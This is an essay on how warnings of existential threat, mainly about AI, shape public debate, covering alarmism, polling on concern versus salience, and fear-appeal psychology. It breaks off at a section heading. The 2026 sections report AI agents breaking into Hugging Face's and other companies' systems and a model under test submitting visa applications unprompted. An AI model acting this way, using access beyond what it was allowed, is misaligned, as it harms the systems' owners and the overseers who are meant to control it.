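# Existential-threat warnings and debate about the long-run future: how they open it and how alarmism undermines it

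## What existential-threat warnings are meant to do

An existential-threat warning is a public claim that some development endangers humanity's survival or its whole future. Physicists have made such claims about nuclear weapons, climate scientists about climate change, and epidemiologists about pandemics. The best-known warnings of the 2020s concern artificial intelligence (AI), and, oddly, some of them come from people who build it.

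People who warn of a threat to humanity often want more than survival. They hope the warnings will shift public attention from getting through the next few years to choosing a direction for the long run: what to build, how fast, and under whose authority. The warnings may not have that effect. Critics, along with some worried advocates, argue that overstatement destroys the trust such a debate needs. If warnings do shift attention but overstatement destroys trust, advocates have a problem, because the wording that attracts the most attention may also do the most damage to trust.

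### AI warnings from 2014 to 2026

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced a wide readership to the argument that machines much cleverer than people could escape human control. In March 2023, researchers and executives signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months; more than 27,000 people had signed by early May. At the end of that month, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and academic scientists signed a one-sentence statement, released with the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), that ranked the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) argued without hedging that if humanity came into conflict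 with a superintelligence, the contest would not even be close. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement on its safety and public support for it. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, wrote in a post that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post drew over 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*.

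### How a warning might open a debate, or spoil one

The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement wrote in a preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short sentence might "open up discussion". The German broadcaster DW quoted the preamble in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

Such warnings are meant to create what philosophers and economists call common knowledge, where everyone knows a thing and everyone knows that the others know it. Two researchers may each privately fear the worst but keep quiet because colleagues might laugh, and each takes the other's silence for disagreement. When famous people sign a short public statement of that fear, both researchers can see that it is common and that the other has seen this too, so speaking up is less risky. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For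 Now*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defends the October 2025 statement on this ground and adds that signatories need not have a particular policy ready. The policy analyst Dean Ball, whose objections Mowshowitz reports, thinks the lack of a policy is a problem, because any workable version of the ban "would not feel nice to sign".

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said in 2023 that people needed to have the conversations nuclear scientists had before they built the atomic bomb. Those conversations took place mostly in secret, among people with security clearances, and the public learned of the bomb when it fell on Hiroshima. A warning about AI could likewise get experts talking freely to one another without achieving the larger goal of having society decide what to do.

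When someone overstates a threat, and the harm doesn't arrive or the evidence turns out to be weaker than it sounded, people trust the speaker less and discount the next warning, even if that one is sound. They may also trust similar speakers less. Mowshowitz says something close to this happened after the 2023 pause letter, which he did not sign but was at first glad to see. In his account, the letter weakened the extinction statement that came two months later, and opponents have used it for years to mock people who never wanted such a pause. This is one participant's recollection, and he objects more to an overreaching demand than to an inflated estimate of danger, but it suggests that one group's letter can damage other people's reputations.

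A harsher version comes from the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation. Its *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* argues that riding a wave of panic does not necessarily produce lasting rules, and that the continued absence of a dystopian superintelligence has already led to a backlash. The evidence for the backlash is thin. The foundation reads the change of name from Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 to Paris's AI *Action* Summit in early 2025 as a turn away from a focus on risk. But the forecasts of doom it mentions run to 2030, so none of them had failed by then. The foundation itself says that rivalry with China and a new US administration were pushing in the same direction.

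### What the terms mean

Framing an issue means emphasising some of its aspects, and so suggesting what kind of problem it is. A journalist can write about the same AI data centre in terms of electricity bills, jobs, or human extinction. Existential-threat framing presents an issue as a danger to humanity's survival or its whole future.

Bostrom gave existential risk a more technical meaning. It covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". So humanity could survive and still suffer an existential catastrophe. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count, as would a collapse from which civilisation never recovered.

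Philosophers still disagree about exactly what counts as an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) asks, among other things, whether to judge a catastrophe by how history turns out or by how far an event damages humanity's prospects at the time. She also asks whether "prospects" should mean expected value, which is the worth of each possible future weighted by its probability, or potential, which is roughly the best future still within reach. If a war left a few thousand survivors who could rebuild everything but almost certainly wouldn't, expected value would collapse, while potential, on a generous reading, would be intact.

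The word in Bostrom's definition that matters most for public debate is probably "desirable". Nobody can say whether a permanent state of the world counts as a catastrophe without a view about which futures are worth having, and people disagree about that. Discussing existential risk in the full sense therefore involves asking which future to choose. Listeners may miss that question because of the term itself. *Existential risk is badly named and leads to narrow focus*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "existential" suggests only a threat to existence. The audience therefore thinks of extinction, even though the speaker may also mean lost potential.

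A long-run collective choice is a decision a society makes together about its lasting direction, such as whether to build a technology, how fast, and under whose control. Human cloning and heritable genetic modification, which the Future of Life Institute cited as technologies on which societies have "hit pause", are precedents of a sort.

Concern and salience are two measures of public opinion that are easy to confuse. Concern is how worried people say they are about an issue when asked, while salience is how high they rank it among all the issues that matter to them. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll that measured concern, in which 61 percent of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future. Someone can sincerely give that answer and then vote based on rents and hospital waiting times. A debate about the long run needs some salience because it competes with other issues for people's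 and parliaments' time.

Credibility, finally, is how far an audience believes a source, given the source's record, competence and apparent motives. A source may satisfy an audience on only some of these. A listener may accept that an AI engineer understands the machines, for example, and still suspect the engineer of trying to sell something.

### "Will this kill us?" and "Should we build it?"

The Future of Life Institute defines superintelligence as AI able to outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. If engineers showed, to every expert's satisfaction, that such a system would never injure anyone, the answer to "Will this kill us?" would be no.

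Whether superintelligence should be built, and who should decide, would remain largely unsettled even if it were harmless. It might still do nearly all paid work, and a single company or government might own it. Some people would welcome a world in which machines make the discoveries, while others would find it a bleak place to bring up children, and no further safety test would settle their disagreement. The October 2025 statement, quoted in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, therefore has a condition about safety, which is scientific consensus, and a separate condition about whether to build it, which is "strong public buy-in".

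The survival question is mainly factual. Specialists have an advantage in answering it, and almost everyone wants the same answer. On the choice question, specialists can say what is possible and what trade-offs it would involve, but they have no special standing to decide what people should want, and several answers may be reasonable.

My best reconstruction is that advocates expect a warning about survival to lead to a debate about choice because anyone who demands a stop assumes that someone *can* stop.

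People often talk about technology as if no one could control its course. Once they accept that a society may halt a technology because it is dangerous, they have accepted that introducing it is a choice, and they can start asking what besides danger should guide that choice. But they may not go on to ask this, since a frightened public may want only to be rid of the danger and have no interest in discussing what makes a good society.

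### Alarmism and false alarms

Alarmism is best understood as warning more strongly, more certainly or with a nearer date than the evidence available at the time supports. People often use "alarmist" to mean that a speaker frightened them or that nothing happened afterwards, but neither is a good test of whether a warning was alarmist.

The climate researcher James Risbey (2008), in *The new climate discourse*, shows how to apply such a standard. He asked whether the ordinary understanding of terms people were using about climate change, including "catastrophic", "urgent" and "irreversible", was consistent with the science, inconsistent with it, or ambiguous. On balance he found the terms consistent with the science, so the language was alarming because the findings were alarming. He acknowledges a weakness in his method, which is that such words are imprecise and give a speaker latitude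 that a number or a date would not.

Speakers can also understate a threat. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012) describe restraint as a community norm in science that leads many scientists to do so. An audience used to understatement may well find an accurate warning shrill.

The asteroid 2024 YR4 is a clear example of a sound warning about a threat that didn't materialize. In early 2025 astronomers were tracking it, and it had some chance of striking Earth on 22 December 2032. The European Space Agency's estimate rose to 2.8% on 18 February, as ESA recounts in *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*. New telescope observations halved it the next day, and within days astronomers had ruled out almost all the remaining impact orbits. The astronomers had made no mistake, since they should expect only about one in 36 asteroids with a 2.8% chance of impact to hit. But a commentator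 who announced on 18 February that the asteroid *would* hit would have been an alarmist, even if it had later hit.

Predictions do sometimes come true by luck. The Japanese manga artist Ryo Tatsuki, who claimed to dream about the future, published a book in the 1990s whose cover mentioned a great disaster in March 2011. The Tohoku earthquake and tsunami struck that month. A later edition predicted another disaster in July 2025. The Japan Fact-check Center's *Will a Major Earthquake Strike Japan in July 2025?* found no scientific basis for the prediction, but many travellers from Hong Kong stayed away. The disaster did not happen, yet SoraNews24's *Airport in Japan still reporting loss of tourists after manga's disaster prediction* (2025) reported that tourism was still affected in late August.

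| | Disaster follows | No disaster follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence at the time justified the warning** | US forecasters warned New Orleans about Hurricane Katrina in August 2005, and the city flooded. A sound warning that came true. | ESA gave asteroid 2024 YR4 a 2.8% chance of impact, then all but ruled it out. A false alarm without alarmism. |
| **Evidence at the time did not justify it** | Tatsuki's cover named March 2011, the month of the Tohoku disaster. A groundless warning that came true by luck. | Tatsuki's prediction for July 2025 failed. Alarmism and a false alarm together. |

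A false alarm, then, is any warning not followed by the predicted harm, whether or not the warning was reasonable. The right-hand column also includes cases in which people listened and acted. The philosopher Hans Jonas, quoted in *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith* (Claremont Review of Books), wrote that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", and thought it deeply unjust to mock the prophet afterwards because things turned out well. He has a point, but anyone whose prediction fails can use the same defence. It should persuade only when someone can say which action averted the harm, and how.

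If a warning of human extinction comes true, nobody is left to record it, so any living audience will find that all past warnings of extinction failed. This holds whether the people who gave them were foolish or were right about a one-in-five chance each time. The unbroken run of failures is therefore much weaker evidence against the next warning than it seems. It is not evidence for the next warning either, which has to be judged on the reasons given for it.

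With AI, the dispute is entirely about those reasons. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%, as Lichtenberg (2026) recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Even at 20%, the most likely outcome by far is no catastrophe. But Hinton's figure is an expert's judgement and doesn't rest on anything like an orbit calculation, so two people can agree on what alarmism means and still disagree about whether Hinton is guilty of it. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation regards the arrival of human-level AI as pure speculation, while Yudkowsky and Soares consider the danger nearly certain.

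The AI warnings also differ in how specific and certain they are. The 2023 extinction statement gives neither a probability nor a date, which makes it hard to accuse of overstatement and equally hard to check. Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain of extinction, but only if someone builds superintelligence. Coxon gave a date but qualified it with "could", so his sentence will not strictly have been wrong if 2031 arrives and everyone is still here. The public may still judge it wrong if people remember the date and forget the "could".

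A warning can lead to a long-run collective choice only if several steps succeed in order. It must first win attention. Whether people then act or look away may depend on efficacy, the belief that an effective response exists and that they can carry it out. A debate about what to choose may follow, unless leaders persuade the public that the threat justifies exceptional measures, a process that scholars of international relations call securitisation. Finally, how credible people found this warning affects how many of them will listen to the next.

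## How warnings win attention, and whether they displace other concerns

Opinion surveys can overstate how much public attention warnings about AI have won. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. As in other polls, around 60 percent said that losing control of AI concerned them. But respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment in importance. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report both findings in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and ask how campaigners could close the gap between people's concern about AI and the priority they give it.

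When a poll asks about each issue separately, people can say they are concerned about all of them. Ranking the issues makes people choose which ones concern them most. Suppose a hundred voters all rate their worry about AI at seven out of ten and their worry about rent at eight. They are all concerned about AI, but none of them would rank it first. Rent is also a more immediate problem than extinction because it is due every month.

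Trippenbach and colleagues add a less obvious reason. They think most people see AI as one of several connected social and economic pressures that make life less stable, rather than as a separate problem. In the Seismic survey, 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. If this reading is right, someone who ranks unemployment first may be thinking partly of AI, and the ranking understates concern about AI. It probably doesn't understate concern about extinction, which doesn't clearly belong under unemployment or mental health.

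Salience matters for policy because politicians can safely ignore a view that most voters hold and few vote on. The companies a law would regulate remember it, and they can spend money at the next election. Trippenbach and colleagues, drawing on earlier political science, say that elites and institutions largely determine policy on low-salience issues. They expect AI to follow the pattern of cryptocurrency, whose industry lobbied very successfully in Washington, and they point to new political funds to elect American legislators who oppose AI regulation.

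They also cite campaigns on civil rights, climate and guns that made an issue more prominent and so put it on the political agenda. Their evidence for actual policy change is a count of nearly 300 American interest groups credited with some policy outcome since 1945. The count shows that organised pressure can work, but not how often, because it leaves out the groups that campaigned and got nothing.

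One of their examples, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, is awkward for their case because it drew attention to nuclear war, a threat that was both existential and, for most viewers, hypothetical. They answer that nuclear war wasn't really remote from experience in 1983, since everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions of people remembered bombed cities. Nobody has comparable memories of an AI catastrophe. The distinction seems fair, though it suggests that a warning of extinction may win attention once something has happened that people can picture.

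Their evidence that the AI warnings had not done so by late 2025 comes from search trends. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the 2023 pause letter, the extinction statement and Britain's AI Safety Summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, then rose when newspapers reported on young people who had killed themselves after becoming attached to chatbots.

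Search data is a rough guide to salience. People search for things they want to know more about, and a news story with a name, a family and a lawsuit gives them more to look up than a one-sentence statement does. Search indices also usually scale a series to its highest point, so a large spike can make earlier rises hard to see. The researchers also have a stake in the answer. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for audiences it can mobilise, and they were arguing for campaigns about jobs and children (extinction came last of six themes in their own message test). Still, if the 2023 warnings had made many people wonder what governments should do, the search data should have shown some trace of it.

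SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) collects other signs of low salience, some stronger than others. In March 2026 Gallup asked Americans how much they worried about 16 domestic issues. Healthcare came top, with 61 percent worrying about it a great deal, and AI was not on the list. Because Gallup wrote the list, AI's absence from it doesn't support the essay's conclusion that people don't volunteer AI as a worry. Protest turnout is better evidence. On 28 February 2026 about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, in what the campaign group PauseAI described as the largest protest yet specifically about AI safety.

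### The warnings of autumn 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a seven-post thread. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

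The view counts that made the thread famous are for its opening post, which had reached 169 million views by 13 September, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). That post accuses the companies of recklessness and does not mention extinction. The sentence about AI killing everyone by the end of the decade is in the third post, which had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it on 10 September. That is still a large audience for a researcher few people had heard of. But the accusation drew more views than the forecast, though a view means only that a post appeared on somebody's screen.

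On 9 September Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, which he offered as a personal belief with no calculation behind it. He also conceded that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligent systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The number made headlines, including Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. Two more Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution".

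Others had left with similar messages before Coxon. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, in which he complained that safety had lost out to products, drew about 6 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. The blogger paddo thinks Coxon's warning was received differently because senior people still working at the companies confirmed what he said, whereas the earlier leavers' former colleagues stayed silent. This is the common-knowledge effect that the organisers of the 2023 statement hoped for, and it may well be part of the explanation. But Coxon, unlike Leike and Sharma, wrote after the Hugging Face break-in, and he also had help from a *Wall Street Journal* exclusive published 18 minutes before his thread appeared. One case can't show which of these factors mattered most.

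Not everyone thought the attention was useful. Forlini (2026) complained in the *Fortune* article *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* that Coxon failed to say what people were supposed to do about the danger. Coxon did suggest that the answer might include "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", and he objected to a private company deciding when to enter the last stage of the race. But those are matters for governments, and the thread gave readers nothing they could do themselves that week.

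Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the 3,800-word essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September (*New York Times*, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown*, 2026). The next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The essay gives two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

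Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with access similar to that of employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to having such evaluators. Amodei said explicitly that "pacing" did not mean halting training or technical progress, so he agreed with Coxon about the danger but not the remedy. He also dismissed the idea of a pause in 2023, saying that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. He argued that extra time in 2026 would be useful for research and would allow the "necessary public deliberations" about how society uses AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all endorsed the essay.

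Asked on 11 September whether he had concerns about extinction, President Trump said he had none and that his concern was losing the AI race. He later called fears of extinction a hoax. On 29 September he nevertheless brought the companies to the White House to sign a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. They also said they would work to stop their systems from hacking or entering other systems "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

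The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", Amodei called it "a start", and the president's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which campaigners use for the particular kind of AI they want to ban.

A task force followed within a week, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as Ruberry (2026) reported on 4 October in *Trump unveils AI task force*. On 3 December it met the signatories (the White House now listed Musk's SpaceX in place of his xAI) and announced deadlines for their commitments. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to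 have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

### What the polls measured

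Within days of Coxon's thread, the firm Public First asked American adults how great a risk there was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. It questioned 2,064 people online for Politico on 13–15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent said it was almost certain, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). That headline goes beyond the poll, which asked about the size of the risk, because someone can think a risk moderate without being terrified of it. The question also set no date, whereas Coxon and Hubinger were talking about the next few years.

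CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that most wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25 percent had little or no concern. Bull (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, took the headline figure of 64 percent from a survey that the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research released on 8 October.

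| Poll | Date and sample | On the danger | On the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo News/YouGov, in SmarterArticles | October 2025; 1,770 US adults | 53% think it somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity; 63% that it will escape human control | |
| Politico/Public First, in The Express Tribune | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 US adults | 63% see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 48% would pause because AI is "good enough"; 31% would continue for the benefits |
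| Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | 17–20 September 2026; nationwide US poll | 73% worry that companies haven't done enough to prevent serious harm to society | 55% say slowing down would be good |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026; US adults | 73% are very or somewhat concerned about a threat to human survival | 30% would stop until safety can be evaluated; 47% would slow down |
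| AP-NORC, in Bull | Published 8 October 2026; US poll | | 64% say AI is developing too fast |

The polls on AI's pace disagree less than they seem to, because they offered different choices. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and 30 percent chose stopping while nearly half chose slowing down. Politico found 48 percent for a pause, but the only alternative was carrying on, so people who wanted something in between had to pick a side. Its two statements also included reasons, and someone might want a pause without agreeing that AI is good enough. In every one of these polls that asked, more Americans want AI to go slower than want it to continue as it is. How many want it to stop depends heavily on how the pollster asks.

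Politico's respondents also differed by party more on whether to support a pause than on how they saw the danger. Seventy percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60 percent of Trump voters. A pause had the support of 58 percent of Harris voters and 44 percent of Trump voters.

The polls don't support SmarterArticles' claim that belief in the danger "rose on cue". In October 2025, YouGov asked whether the destruction of humanity was *likely*, and 53 percent said it was. In September 2026, Politico asked how large the risk was, and 63 percent called it at least moderate. A person who gives extinction a one-in-ten chance, as Hubinger roughly does, could truthfully tell YouGov that it was unlikely and tell Politico that the risk was significant. Only 37 percent chose Politico's "almost certain" or "significant" answers. Depending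 on which answers are counted, belief rose by ten points in a year or fell by sixteen. The 61 percent in the poll that the Center for AI Safety cited in 2023 also makes a sharp rise look doubtful, though that poll used different wording again.

YouGov's figure does count against one explanation for low salience. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the public considered catastrophe from AI unlikely, but a majority had told YouGov the opposite a month earlier. Perhaps respondents were only agreeing with a gloomy statement, in which case polls about extinction are weak evidence in either direction.

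Quinnipiac offers the fairest comparison over time because it asked the same question in March and September 2026, whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. In September, 53 percent said more harm and 34 percent said more good, which Quinnipiac describes as little changed since March. The Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's thread, Hubinger's estimate and Amodei's essay all came between the two polls. The question covered only daily life, so worry about extinction may have risen in that time. General concern about AI had already grown before the autumn's warnings. Pew Research Center found that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI by mid-2026, up from 37 percent in 2021.

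Even a clear jump in concern would not show that Coxon caused it. By the time Public First began its interviews on 13 September, people had heard about the break-in, the thread, the replies from Anthropic and Amodei's essay, and no comparable group of Americans had heard about only some of these. Quinnipiac introduced its results as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", a phrase that covers both the incident and the warnings. To separate their effects, a pollster would have needed to ask the same question in June, August and mid-September. A rise by August would point to the break-in, and a later rise to the events of September. A survey already running on 8 September would be better still, because a researcher could compare people who answered just before the thread with those who answered just after.

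The break-in probably made the thread more believable, and the thread gave people a reason to care about a break-in that had hurt nobody. If each worked partly through the other, the thread may have had no separate effect that better timing could reveal.

The polls don't measure salience, because none of the questions in the table had respondents weigh AI against issues such as rents or healthcare. SmarterArticles' claim that "nothing happened" after the September warnings has little support, since the march of 300 people and the Gallup survey both took place months earlier.

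### Whether the warnings changed policy

The thread cannot have prompted the bill to ban artificial superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled two weeks later, on 23 September, because they had announced it on 3 September, before Coxon resigned. Amodei's essay came out four days after the thread, but neither of the two reasons he gives for changing his mind is an employee's resignation. The essay is long and sets out a three-part programme, so it may already have been under way. The thread could still have hastened it, or helped prompt three rival executives to voice support.

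Reporters at the time traced the accord to specific incidents. Basu presents it as Washington's response to an alarming run of AI safety failures. Reuters, in an article carried by The Straits Times, says the administration was under scrutiny after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems. The companies' promise about unintended access fits that explanation. So does the task force's first action, which followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, as Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* on 13 October. The president who signed the accord thinks extinction is a hoax, so a government can evidently act on such incidents while rejecting the extinction warnings that campaigners attach to them.

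The extinction warnings may still have had an effect. They may have made the incidents harder for the White House to dismiss, and an official influenced by a viral thread would have little reason to admit it.

Basu sums up the terms of the accord as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The companies did not agree to slow down, though polls had just found that more Americans favoured a slower pace than the present one. This outcome is what one would expect if concern is widespread but salience is low, because the people making the deal can then settle the matter among themselves. But one would also expect it from a president who believes that America must win a race against China, so the accord is weak evidence for the theory. The AI issue that did seem likely to lose votes was local opposition to data centres over electricity demand and household bills, which Reuters described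 as a problem for Republicans in the November elections. When a reporter raised it, Trump answered that technology companies would work to make communities "happy" about the building.

### Whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

Critics have objected since at least 2023 that extinction warnings draw attention away from other concerns. A *Nature* editorial that June, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that talk of AI destroying humanity suits technology companies and hinders regulation of the harms AI already causes. Critics repeated the objection more loudly after Coxon's thread. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the *Guardian* that Terminator scenarios were a large distraction from real issues, and the science writer Ball (2026) made the same complaint in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from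 its real problems*.

The charge rests on the idea that attention is scarce, so that people who start worrying about extinction must worry less about something else. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this idea for individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance, which stops researchers from choosing a hypothesis after seeing the data. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, some read headlines about harms it does now, such as discrimination and misinformation, and others read headlines about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how worried participants were about catastrophe and about immediate harms.

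Headlines about AI catastrophe raised participants' worry about catastrophe but did not lower their worry about immediate harms such as biased decisions or lost jobs. If the critics were right about individuals, worry about immediate harms should have fallen. Participants were much more worried about these harms than about catastrophe, even after reading that AI might end humanity.

With so many participants, the experiments would probably have detected a large drop in worry about present harms. But people read only a handful of headlines and answered soon afterwards, and years of heavy coverage might have a different effect. Hoes and Gilardi also measured concern rather than salience, and one issue can push another down when people have to rank them. Their experiments show that extinction headlines don't make people stop caring about bias, but not which issue the same people would ask a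 politician to deal with first.

Evidence from outside the laboratory fits the experiments fairly well. In August 2025, after more than two years of prominent extinction warnings, news about suicides, a harm already happening, led Americans and others to search for "AI regulation". Late in September 2026, after three weeks of headlines about the end of humanity, Quinnipiac asked Americans whether they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose people using AI, and 33 percent chose autonomous agents. These results suggest that if the warnings were displacing other worries about AI, they were doing so slowly.

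The *Nature* editorial, though, was mainly about regulation, and no experiment on newspaper readers can show whether warnings displace other concerns there. Parliamentary committees, ministries and research funders have limited time, staff and money, even if people can worry about several things at once. Lawmakers could spend a session on superintelligence while all their constituents still cared about discrimination in hiring.

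Evidence about institutions is patchier and mixed. The British government founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on the most serious risks rather than on bias or freedom of speech. This is close to what the critics feared, that a public body would set aside a present harm in favour of graver ones. But those graver risks were largely matters of national security and crime, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, which a government could prioritise without being influenced by warnings of extinction.

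The European Union, by contrast, kept rules on present harms in its AI Act when talk of extinction was as fashionable as it had ever been. Negotiators agreed the law in December 2023, half a year after the extinction statement. It bans social scoring and puts many of its most detailed duties on systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing. Lawmakers added obligations for the most powerful general models alongside these rules. This one law can't settle whether extinction warnings displace other concerns, since the Commission had proposed most of it in 2021 and a draft that old is hard to displace. The warnings might have more influence over what a legislature takes up next.

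A better test would follow the same institutions over time, counting bills, hearings, staff and grants for each kind of harm before and after a burst of coverage of extinction risk. It would also need to measure the total money and committee time given to AI. If the warnings increase that total, work on present harms could grow in absolute terms while shrinking as a share of the field, and each side could cite one of those changes as evidence.

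In the autumn of 2026, the line between present and future harms became harder to draw. The break-in at Hugging Face had already happened, so it counts as a present harm from AI, but Amodei also cited it as a reason to fear something far worse. An auditor who checks whether a model enters systems it should not is working on both problems at once, and it would be odd to say that one distracts her from the other. Hiring discrimination and job losses don't overlap with future dangers in this way. The commitments reported from the White House accord cover audits, oversight and unintended access, but leave out both of those harms.

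## How audiences respond to frightening messages

People who notice a frightening warning don't always act on it. Some put it out of their minds, and others decide that whoever gave it is trying to manipulate them. Psychologists have studied these reactions since the 1950s, mostly with messages about personal health topics such as smoking, dental hygiene and condoms. They call these messages fear appeals because they describe a danger to get people to follow a recommendation. Warnings about AI are unusual fear appeals, because many recommend nothing the listener could do.

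### Witte's model of threat and efficacy

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) to explain why some fear appeals work and others fail. The model builds on an older distinction between controlling a danger and controlling one's fear of it. A smoker can reduce the danger by quitting, or reduce the fear by turning the packet over to hide the warning.

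As Witte (1995) explains in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, people first judge the threat by considering how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). Anyone who finds the threat trivial or unlikely to affect them considers the message no further, and it has no effect. In 1988, for example, American health and environmental officials said that 80 million households should test their homes for radon, a gas that can cause lung cancer. The test was cheap and simple, but few people responded because most assumed their own homes had less radon than average.

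People who do feel threatened then judge efficacy, which Witte divides into response efficacy, the belief that the recommended action works, and self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry it out. If the message doesn't address either, people rely on past experience.

In Witte's account, the perceived threat determines how strongly people react, and perceived efficacy determines whether they act or defend themselves. As long as people think they can cope, they try to control the danger by changing their minds, making plans or acting. Once the threat seems greater than anything they can do about it, they mostly try to control their fear. They may avoid the subject, deny the danger, or decide that the message is manipulative and resist it, which psychologists call reactance.

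Witte calls the crossover the critical point. People who are confident in the remedy never reach it, however frightening the message becomes, while people with no confidence in it reach it almost at once. For people with moderate confidence, more fear helps for a while and then, quite suddenly, makes them give up. If this is right, a campaigner who makes the danger sound worse without offering a better remedy will eventually start to lose listeners.

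### One AI warning, with and without an action

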